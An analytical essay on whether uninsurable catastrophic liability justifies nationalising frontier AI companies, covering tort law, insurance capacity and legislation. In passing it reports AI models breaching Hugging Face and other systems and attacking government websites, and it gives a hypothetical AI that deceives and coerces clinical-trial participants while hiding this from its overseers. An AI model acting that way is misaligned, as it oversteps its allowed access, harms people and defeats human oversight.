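# Whether uninsurable catastrophic liability justifies nationalising frontier AI companies

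## The argument for nationalisation and the terms it uses

On 17 September 2026 Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, told CNBC that the companies building the most advanced AI might have to ask the US government to nationalise them, that is, to take over their ownership and control. His reason was liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. He argued that if a product can do unlimited damage, its maker may owe unlimited compensation, and only a government can deal with such a debt.

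He had in mind frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so its developer cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it. At the time of the interview, OpenAI and Anthropic were both moving towards a stock market listing. Anthropic had reportedly filed for one confidentially and was hoping for a valuation of $1 trillion or more, according to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*. OpenAI, which had taken early steps towards one, had just disclosed six new cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. These were in addition to a July incident in which one of its models breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

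### What Karp said, and what he put in other people's mouths

The interviewer asked Karp what the risk factors would look like in a frontier developer's S-1. A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public, and the document must set out the main risks to investors. Karp doubted that anyone would file one, then partly took this back ("okay, maybe there will be"). In his view, a company facing such liability has no option except to ask the state for a takeover, in the words "Nationalise us, please". *Palantir CEO Alex Karp reckons OpenAI will never IPO* (Amir, 2026) cites a post on X that summarises the interview and makes a stronger claim, that no public market could absorb the liability. NDTV Profit pointed out that Karp's remarks do not establish that OpenAI cannot list.

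Speaking for himself, Karp said that anyone who builds something that can "destroy 10% of the world" faces civil and criminal liability, which he called the first line of defence against dangerous AI. In the longer quotation in Financial Express' *Can OpenAI go public?*, he described it as a "weird twist" that the companies ask for regulation to escape this liability.

He attributed the wish for nationalisation to the companies, saying he believed their view was that the state must own them because otherwise "every single one of my clients is going to sue". In a remark about poker, he added that people in business often lead others to a conclusion without voicing it. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) observed that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had both called for more government involvement, but that neither had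 mentioned nationalisation.

Karp's remarks are hard to read as a policy proposal. When the interviewer asked whether the government should take the companies over, he was unsure. He imagined a developer offering the government 50% of its business, and predicted that the company's value would collapse at the offer and again when new people joined the board, and that the whole market might fall with it. Il Foglio interprets his remarks as calling the companies' bluff. On this reading, they talk about government involvement to shift their legal liabilities and steady their finances. The same article notes that Karp's book *The Technological Republic* argues for a partnership between the state and the software industry, which is much milder than public ownership. The argument for nationalisation now associated with Karp is largely one he made on behalf of people who had not made it themselves.

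Karp also meant liabilities other than catastrophe. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR CEO Alex Karp Calls For AI Accountability* gives the context of his line about clients who sue. He said Palantir's customers fear that closed AI models (models that only their developer can inspect and run) will absorb their data and business ideas and pass the benefit to competitors. A lawsuit over a company's data and the destruction of a tenth of the world are both liabilities, but they differ enormously in size, in likelihood, and in whether a rich company could pay.

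Karp had been predicting nationalisation for months before he tied it to liability. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted his fear of a "horseshoe effect", in which left and right agree only that the state should take over the technology industry. On 10 June he told CNBC that "the nationalization is coming". His reasons, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *CNBC's interview with Palantir CEO Alex Karp June 10th 2026 (1080p HD)* (2026), were that the gains from AI would go disproportionately to people who are already wealthy and that many workers would be dislocated. He said that within two years the public would find Senator Bernie Sanders's demand for 50% of the companies too modest. The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026) reported that he had spent six months warning AI executives in private. At a Palantir event in June, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Alexander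 Karp on AI regulation*, he mimicked the executives asking why anyone would nationalise companies as likable as theirs.

Karp based those June remarks on a forecast of voters' anger. He described nationalisation then as a threat that the industry could still avert by improving its conduct, whereas in September he described it as protection that the industry would ask for. The liability argument therefore needs its own justification, because the June forecast does not support it.

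Palantir also has money at stake, because customers who believe that OpenAI and Anthropic are heading for ruinous lawsuits have more reason to buy from it. It sells software to governments and armies, and Realtid's *Palantir-vd:ns radikala lösning* notes its extensive contracts with the American state. It also offers companies an alternative to relying on the frontier developers. In the September interview Karp recommended open models, which customers can adapt, with a layer of application software on top, and he credited Palantir and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia with launching this "sovereignty revolution". In July, when CNBC asked him about Palantir's deal with Nvidia, he called the prices that businesses pay for AI a "wealth tax", as SiliconANGLE's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview* (2026) reported.

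Karp's interests are mixed, though. Anthropic integrated its model Claude into Palantir's infrastructure in 2024, so problems at a frontier developer could also hurt Palantir. CEOInterviews' *Alexander Karp on nationalization risk* records him describing nationalisation, with ill-informed regulation as the step before it, as "the primary risk" to Palantir itself. His motives do not make the argument wrong, but its premises need more support than his word.

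### Harm, liability and ownership

Harm is the damage people suffer, and liability is the amount a court can order someone to pay for it. Liability can be far smaller than the harm. A court will generally award nothing if the victims cannot show who caused their loss, the developer broke no legal duty, or the law does not recognise the kind of loss they suffered.

Suppose that an AI system causes $10 trillion of harm, that courts hold its developer liable for $4 trillion, and that the developer's insurance and everything it owns yield $100 billion. The liability gap is the part of a legally owed loss that the developer's insurance and assets cannot pay, which here is $3.9 trillion. The victims also go uncompensated for the other $6 trillion, which nobody legally owes them. Lawyers would call this developer judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too small to pay what a court could order,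 and once the $100 billion is gone, a larger judgment costs it nothing more.

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, whatever the company owes. It does not limit the company's own debts. The developer in the example owes the full $4 trillion and goes bankrupt. A shareholder who paid $10,000 for her shares loses that $10,000, but outside rare cases such as fraud, the victims cannot make her pay the rest of the company's debt. The phrase "unlimited liability" makes it easy to miss that a company's liability can be unlimited while its shareholders' losses are capped.

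"Underwriting" can also cause confusion, because it has two meanings and both come up when a frontier developer goes public. In insurance, it means accepting a risk in return for a premium. The insurer stays exposed for as long as the policy runs, and sometimes for years afterwards while claims come in. When banks underwrite shares, they commit to selling a company's new stock, and investors take on most of the risk once they hold it. A bank might therefore sell an AI company's shares while an insurer refuses to cover an AI catastrophe at any price.

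Nationalisation is the state's acquisition of ownership and control of a company. Regulation leaves both with the private owners but restricts what they may do. For example, a government can require tests before a release, or forbid the release, without owning any shares. A state stake is a minority shareholding without control. By June 2026, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders had each spoken in favour of partial public ownership (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*), and such plans may or may not amount to nationalisation. Karp's imagined offer of 50% is a borderline case. The government would control the company if it had a majority of votes on the board. Otherwise, it would share in the profits and losses while private managers still decided which models to train and when to release them.

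### The five premises

To get from a large liability to state ownership takes several steps, and Karp voiced only some of them. Filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. The possible liability of a frontier developer has no practical limit.
2. Insurers cannot cover it.
3. Stock markets therefore cannot finance the companies adequately.
4. The state can bear the liability, as it does for nuclear weapons.
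5. A state owner would put public safety before profit.

Karp said that the liability is unlimited, doubted that the companies would list on the stock market, and called the government the only way out. In the quotations printed by NDTV and Asianet Newsable, he does not mention insurers, nuclear weapons or how a state owner would behave. His conclusion does not follow without premises on these points. The state would not be needed if insurers could cover the loss, and if a state owner ran the same risks as a private one, nationalisation would change who pays for an accident but not how likely it is.

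The word "therefore" in the premise about stock markets assumes that investors will not hold shares in a company whose worst losses nobody insures. Limited liability is a good reason to doubt that. The word "bear" is ambiguous. It could mean that the state compensates the victims, or that it owns the company that caused the loss but leaves the victims uncompensated, and only compensation closes a liability gap.

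Even if all five premises hold, a defender of nationalisation would have to show that no measure short of ownership would be enough. According to Realtid, Karp holds that only the American state could cap what the companies might owe. That may well be true, but a legislature can cap a company's liability without buying the company. It could also provide a state backstop, a government commitment to pay losses above what private parties can cover. Karp's premises most directly support some role for the state in paying for a catastrophe, and the case for ownership needs further argument.

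He praised liability because it makes developers careful, but nationalising a company to shield it from lawsuits would remove the pressure that he called the first line of defence. The argument therefore needs its premise about safety to make up for that loss. Criminal liability, which he also invoked, fits the scheme poorly because a government can pay a company's damages but cannot take on its managers' prison sentences.

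### Will investors refuse, or will they pay and leave the public with the risk?

People often conflate two contradictory arguments that both start from the lack of insurance for the worst losses. According to the refusal argument, the possible liability will deter investors from funding the companies, so the state must step in as the only remaining source of money. According to the cost-shifting argument, investors will fund the companies willingly because limited liability protects them, while the public carries the worst losses. On that view, the state should own the companies so that the public gets control and a share of the profits in return for the risk it already bears.

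The earlier example shows how much larger the victims' expected loss is than the shareholders'. Suppose the developer has a market value of $1 trillion and the accident has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The shareholders' expected loss, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year. The victims would lose $10 trillion and recover $100 billion, so their expected loss is 1% of $9.9 trillion, or $99 billion a year. If the accident were ten times worse but no more likely, the victims' expected loss would rise to about $1 trillion a year. The shareholders' would stay at $10 billion, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth.

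For investors, then, the size of a catastrophe stops mattering once it is large enough to bankrupt the company, and only its probability counts. This badly weakens the refusal argument that Karp's words suggest, in which the scale of the liability frightens investors away. They could still refuse for other reasons, such as thinking an accident likely or expecting a government to shut the company down after a lesser one. The client lawsuits that Karp talked about could even lower the share price more than the risk of destroying a tenth of the world, since a developer might be able to pay those claims, and would do so with its shareholders' money.

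A successful listing is evidence against the refusal argument. The obvious example is Anthropic's, which RealClearPolitics' *Anthropic IPO Is Worth Celebrating. So Is Fed's Caution* (2026) noted in November. The listing does not refute the cost-shifting argument, because supporters of that argument would expect investors to buy. Karp's doubts about an S-1 belong to the refusal argument. His complaint that the companies want to escape liability for what they build is closer to the cost-shifting argument, and it would still apply however well the shares sold.

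## What it means to say that AI liability is unlimited

Karp's first premise is correct in the sense that no general rule of American law caps the compensation a frontier developer can owe for harm it causes. But how much of a catastrophe's harm became liability would depend on what the victims could prove, and the developer would owe nothing if the catastrophe left no one alive to sue.

### From the harm to the money

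*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers at an AI company ask a new model to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm escapes from the test environment and damages property around the world.

Suppose the worm does $1 trillion of harm (all figures here are invented). Businesses whose machines stayed clean, but whose banks and suppliers stopped working, lose $600 billion. They recover nothing, because negligence law rarely compensates a financial loss that comes without injury or property damage. People abroad who never obtain an enforceable judgment lose $150 billion. People who cannot show that this worm, rather than some other attack, ruined their machines lose another $150 billion. The developer is liable for the remaining $100 billion, but its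 insurance and assets come to $30 billion, so the victims as a group collect three cents for every dollar they lost.

The liability gap in this case is $70 billion. A government that took over the company's debts would owe the victims that amount, but compensating them fully would cost $970 billion. The argument from liability gives the government no reason to pay the other $900 billion.

### What a claimant must prove

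Most such claims would fall under tort law, which lets people sue others for harming them. Each American state has its own version, made mainly by judges. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her a loss of a kind the law compensates.

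Reasonable care can require more than following the industry's habits. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that sailed without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer could likewise lose a case for skipping a cheap test that none of its rivals run.

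Legal scholars disagree about how hard it is to prove such a failure. The law professor Gabriel Weil calls it "extremely difficult" in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, because the claimant has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented her injury, and under current law "don't build the system" does not count as one. Ramakrishnan is less pessimistic, at least about flagrant misbehaviour, where he expects claimants to find evidence of carelessness if they can afford to look for it. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, has already alleged that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. To spare such claimants expense and uncertainty, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from the malfunction itself. His optimism is reasonable for failures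 that ordinary testing would have caught, but Weil's view seems to fit better when a catastrophe comes from a new kind of failure that no known precaution would have stopped.

A product liability claim would focus on the product rather than the developer's conduct. The claimant would have to show that the product was defective, for instance that it was less safe than consumers could legitimately expect, and that the defect injured her. But a model may not legally be a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found that the most common view was that software is not a product unless it forms part of a physical one, and Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly resolved the question. The doctrine also depends on commercial distribution, so it does not cover models that a developer runs only in-house, stolen models, or many models released for anyone to download.

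Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger and must pay for the injuries however careful he was. The claimant must still prove that the dangerous activity caused her harm. Courts could decide that training and releasing frontier models is an "abnormally dangerous" activity. But they are slow to add activities to this category, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that they typically refuse to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects already sold.

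Strict liability, which makes developers pay for damage regardless of fault, can give them less reason to be careful than negligence does if an accident would bankrupt them. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule would give it one, because it might escape liability altogether by taking more care.

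Weil argues for strict liability on the grounds that it encourages safety research. Negligence law requires developers only to follow established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. A developer that must pay for accidents regardless of fault has a reason to invent better practices. Strict liability can therefore encourage research into preventing accidents the company would survive, but the incentive weakens for larger ones.

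Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for commercial AI distributors could leave the victims it is meant to protect worse off. He says its supporters overlook the much higher cost of insuring against injury through the liability system.

### Losses that the law leaves where they fall

Causation is hard to prove under all of these rules. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. If she finds out, the developer can blame the firm that adapted the model, the firm that built an application on it, and the criminal.

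Developers may also escape liability when a third party misuses their model, because courts tend to excuse a defendant who could not have foreseen the misuse. Developers' own public warnings weaken this defence, since a company that says terrorists might misuse its model can hardly call such misuse unforeseeable. But judges apply foreseeability flexibly, and some have shielded gun makers even from liability for foreseeable misuse because they considered such liability socially undesirable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the states could differ over AI as they have over guns and mass shootings.

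Developers can escape liability for purely financial losses even when the facts are undisputed. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions through its developer's negligence and defrauds a customer. A human seller would be liable for fraud, but the software cannot be sued because it is not a legal person, and the developer generally has no duty to protect strangers from economic loss. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. If courts accepted this, developers' liability for financial harm would grow considerably.

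A victim abroad must first establish which country's courts can hear the case and whose law applies. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. He did not sue, and his was a simple case with one victim and one developer. Tran also imagines a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. Patients given wrong information would have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. The local company may also have much less money than the developer.

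Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have limited companies' liability for large-scale harm on the basis that "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair or bad for society. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court of California ruled in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* that employers have no duty to keep their workers from bringing Covid-19 home to their families, citing the consequences for the community. This counts against Karp's premise, because judges are most likely to limit liability when it would otherwise be unlimited.

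### Extinction, and Weil's proposal to charge for it in advance

Nobody can sue after human extinction, so a developer that caused it would owe nothing. The same would be true in practice of a disaster that left many people alive but no working courts. Karp's example of destroying 10% of the world might leave both claimants and courts, but the damages would far exceed what it takes to bankrupt the developer. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* attributes most of the expected harm from AI to catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. If that is right, ordinary liability gives developers little reason to avoid those catastrophes.

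Weil proposes to charge for these accidents before they happen. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far worse, the court would add punitive damages, an award on top of compensation, to reflect the catastrophe that did not occur. Weil (2024), *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that comes to $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

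A $2 billion award makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if a deployment like this one is certain to end in a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the developer would pay an average of $200 million per deployment, a tenth of the expected harm. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, and an award that large could raise the problem of bankruptcy again.

Existing law is a serious obstacle, as Weil acknowledges. Courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they have no precedent for basing an award on harm that never occurred. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would satisfy the constitution's guarantee of due process, and the multiple in Weil's example is 200. He replies that state courts can change the common-law requirements,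 and that doing so would fit the purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that compensation alone would not. He thinks the change is more likely to come from legislation, which would also let developers know the rules before the first accident.

Nobody knows how to measure a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, and if the true figure were 0.02%, the right award would be a tenth as large. Weil answers that any policy to reduce AI risk assumes some estimate of it, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make that estimate because it has seen how the system failed. The point about juries is persuasive, but the first point is weaker because a regulator can order a safety test without deciding whether to value the risk at $200 million or $2 billion.

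In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that the scheme would not work for catastrophes that come without smaller incidents as warnings. Developers might also learn to prevent the small, embarrassing failures and leave the large risk unchanged. When a commenter on his summary raised a similar worry, Weil answered that the award should depend heavily on how far the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large one. That would help, but the jury would have to estimate a second quantity as uncertain as the first.

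Ramakrishnan points out that fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the dangers of their own models, although society depends on them to do both. This problem affects all liability but would probably be worse under Weil's scheme. If juries set awards by the size of the risk, an internal study that finds a 0.2% chance of catastrophe would expose the developer to much larger awards. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities might counteract this, because a developer would have to convince an insurer that its model was safe before deploying it. Weil was still advocating the whole framework in February 2026, in a talk that Harvard Law School announced as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

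### Claims that developers already face

The money that developers have paid so far has little to do with catastrophe. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated copies of their books, and its insurance did not cover all of it, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement came to about $3,000 per work before legal costs, which implies about 500,000 works. US copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work, as other writers pointed out in a separate suit described in Business Standard's *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'*, so the legal maximum for that many works would be $75 billion.

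Here liability could have been much larger than the harm. Losing the sale of one book costs an author less than $150,000, the ceiling Congress set by statute, but a claimant need not prove a loss of that size. Many standardised claims like these might therefore threaten a developer sooner than a disaster would. Litigation has also continued since the settlement, because the writers in the later suit rejected the class-action route and want a jury to assess each claim.

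Anthropic's uncapped indemnities to its customers, which Sellers reports from the company's prospectus, come closest to literally unlimited liability. In an indemnity of this kind, Anthropic promises to cover a customer's legal losses from certain claims, with no maximum. It owes no more than its customers lose, but many customers could face the same claim at once.

The lawsuit closest to Karp's scenario seeks a court order to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Four advocacy groups, among them Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed it in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The groups rely on California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. In their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their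 own tech*, they contend that the companies know they have "no reliable method to control their AI systems".

The injury the groups claim for themselves is modest. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. They probably had to claim such a loss, because a private party can sue under that statute only if it has lost money or property. The statute provides for court orders and the return of money, but not for damages. A victory could therefore block the developers' future products, but it would not create the enormous debt that Karp described.

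States have sued too. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and other alleged dangers of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They want financial penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values. Such penalties generally go to the state, so they increase what a developer owes without compensating victims.

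### The 2026 intrusions as liability cases

In 2026 AI agents entered the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face in July, and attacked government websites. An organisation in Hugging Face's position could sue the developer in negligence for the cost of investigating the breach and restoring its systems, and for business lost in the meantime. Such a claim seems plausible given Van der Merwe and colleagues' worm, which also escaped from a test. Product liability would not help where the developer was still testing the model and had sold nothing. The developer's best defence might be that the losses are purely economic, but the claimant would answer that interference with its computers is damage to property.

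Users of a breached platform would find it harder to recover damages, because negligence law seldom compensates emotional and economic losses such as anxiety about exposed data and the expense of protecting an account. A public body could claim its own repair costs. None of these claimants could easily sue for an intentional wrong, because the developer did not intend the intrusion and the law does not attribute intentions to software.

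A company of OpenAI's size could probably afford such claims, but after one publicised intrusion, a developer can no longer say that the next was unforeseeable. If it carried on without better safeguards, a court might find it reckless, which would allow punitive damages under existing law. The intrusions also resemble the incidents Weil wants courts to use, since a system did limited harm by acting outside its developer's intentions. A jury would still have to decide how likely the same failure was to end in catastrophe.

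### Bills that would change what developers owe

Legislatures have mostly moved to widen liability, usually with chatbots in mind. In Congress, the AI-LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under federal rules modelled on product liability, which could avoid the dispute over whether a model is a product. A Michigan bill would let minors harmed by companion chatbots seek damages, including punitive damages, and a Florida bill would allow claims of up to $10,000 per violation. California already lets people harmed by companion chatbots sue. It also bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, which could matter in a case about an intrusion. Ramakrishnan, who lists these measures, also includes California's and New York's laws on frontier developers, which require safety frameworks and incident reports. Those laws could widen liability indirectly, because courts often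 treat breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

A legislature could narrow liability by protecting developers that comply with regulation from lawsuits. Ordinarily, compliance is necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Karp and David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump on AI, both suspect the companies of wanting to accept regulation in return for this protection. In September 2026 Sacks told them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", as Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* reported. His confidence in product liability is hard to reconcile with its limits, since it may not apply to models at all and does not cover models that a developer uses only in-house.

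The other way to narrow liability is to cap it. Kierans and colleagues observe that the American cap on liability for nuclear power accidents does not limit the actual risk of harm. If a statute had capped the developer's liability for the worm at $10 billion, the company could have paid in full, closing the liability gap. But the worm would still have done $1 trillion of harm, and its victims would have collected $10 billion instead of $30 billion.

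## How much AI risk private insurers can cover

Insurers almost certainly could not cover a frontier developer's liability for a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions of dollars. To that extent, the second premise of the argument for nationalisation is sound. But insurers cover airlines and nuclear operators for billions of dollars, and so far they have offered AI developers only a small fraction of that amount.

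Unlimited liability does not in itself make a risk uninsurable, because almost every policy has a limit on what the insurer will pay. One insurer can cover the first $100 million of a developer's liability and another the next $100 million, and neither has to pay more than its share. The total cover available depends on insurance capacity, which is the largest loss that insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) are together willing and able to cover.

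### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers prefer many customers whose losses are unrelated. Suppose 10,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. Their insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $100 million, and the total will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million. Ignoring overheads, a premium of $13,000 per company would cover the claims in nearly every year.

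Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and the only danger is a single flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing each year and would cost every company $1 million. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer will pay either nothing or $10 billion. It therefore needs access to about $10 billion at all times. If the investors who supply that money want an extra 10% a year for putting it at risk, the annual cost rises by $1 billion and the premium to about $110,000 per company. Each company faces the same risk as before, but its insurance costs more than eight times as much.

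Insurers also need to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be, cap the total, and charge a premium that customers can afford. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) adds that losses should be accidental and easy to date, measure and trace to a cause. He also notes that insurability depends heavily on an insurer's appetite for the risk, so a risk can fail some of these tests and still be insured.

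In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine criteria of this kind. AI failed three outright and fully met only one, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Two of the failures were on maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, which here means that customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI. The paper describes the third as the frequency of losses in one place and their average size in another.

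Insurers have little basis for estimating how often catastrophic AI accidents would happen or how large the losses would be. None has happened, so there are no past claims to study, and smaller cases are too varied to help much. CSIS lists losses from false AI output and other AI disputes ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, in a case about an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

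But insurers have priced rare accidents without much data before. Trout cites a 1981 analysis by Chernick and colleagues, which found that nuclear insurers' premiums implied one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned study had estimated one every 20,000 years, and the accident record later showed that the insurers were closer. Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included it in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks then cost the industry $32.5 billion.

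Trout concludes that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have recognised but cannot measure, and badly with dangers they have never considered. Insurers already know that a criminal might use AI to attack a power grid, so they could try to price that risk. They would probably be unprepared for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined, as would a government.

Even for a known danger, an insurer needs information that developers hold. It faces adverse selection, in which the customers with the riskiest systems are the most eager to buy cover, and moral hazard, in which a customer takes more risk because the insurer will bear the loss. Secrecy makes both problems harder to manage. Anthropic restricts access to its model Mythos because of its skill at finding software flaws. Analysts at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted by CSIS, concluded that insurers are left to "price uncertainty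 rather than risk".

The premium is less of an obstacle, at least for the largest developers. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit and expects insurers to ask for more than 10% to cover an AI catastrophe, if they offer cover at all. At 10%, a $300 million policy would cost $30 million a year. Anthropic could easily pay that, since its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But at that price, a developer that puts the chance of a full claim below 10% a year should expect to pay more in premiums than it gets back, and one with plenty of cash may prefer to carry the risk itself.

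### How one model can produce thousands of claims

Developers' contracts help to spread a single failure across many insurance policies. Under OpenAI's standard business terms, a customer can recover no more than it paid the company in the previous twelve months. CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If a model gives dangerous medical advice through a clinic's website, the clinic may have to compensate its patients. It could recover little of that from the developer, so it would turn to its own insurer.

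If 5,000 businesses rely on the same flawed model and each has a policy with a $10 million limit, claims could reach $50 billion. An insurer that sold a tenth of the policies could owe $5 billion. It may have thought its risks were well spread because its customers included hospitals, banks and law firms in different states, and not known that they all depended on one model. Reinsurance would help less than usual, because the same reinsurers may cover many of the insurers that have to pay.

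Kevin Kalinich, who works on intangible assets at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Cyber insurance offers some evidence that private insurers can cover the smaller losses from failures in shared software. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and Trout puts the insured losses at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion. Claims that year still came to only 32.4% of cyber premiums, well below the 90% at which Trout would suspect that insurers were charging too little. Shared software therefore does not make a risk uninsurable when total losses stay in the low billions. But cyber insurers have managed this partly by keeping coverage limits low and excluding many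 catastrophic scenarios, so their record is weak evidence of whether they could cover a loss of $50 billion.

CSIS argues that AI failures are more likely than cyber breaches to hit many companies at once, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to every other company with the same software. The CrowdStrike failure, which CSIS uses as an example, weakens that contrast because one faulty software update disrupted many companies at the same time. AI models may still be riskier for insurers than ordinary software, because businesses use them for decisions about health, credit and employment, where a mistake can harm people as well as interrupt work.

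### What insurers offer and what they exclude

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). National Law Review reported that the company also described the market for AI insurance as "nascent and evolving" and said it might be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms or at all.

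The warning is weak evidence about how much insurers can pay. It contains no figure, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings. The warning does show that investors knew about the problem before they bought.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, with Aon as the broker. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that sources disputed the figure. Even $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors in its copyright settlement. Kalinich said insurers do not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models.

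OpenAI and Anthropic considered paying claims with money raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. They have also reportedly explored captives, which are insurance companies that businesses set up and own to insure themselves. A captive can give its owner access to reinsurers, but the owner still bears any loss that isn't reinsured.

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very quickly with very little insurance for their largest risks, and the lack of cover has not yet left them short of money. CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. That is plainly false of these two companies, though it may be true of a small clinic whose landlord and clients demand proof of insurance.

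Insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from the ordinary policies that other businesses hold. Most of those policies were written before generative AI became common and do not mention it, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never priced. They call this "silent" cover. In January 2026, a standard exclusion for generative AI took effect in the wording that many American insurers use for general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Some are very broad. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer might refuse to pay just because the claimant alleged that AI was involved.

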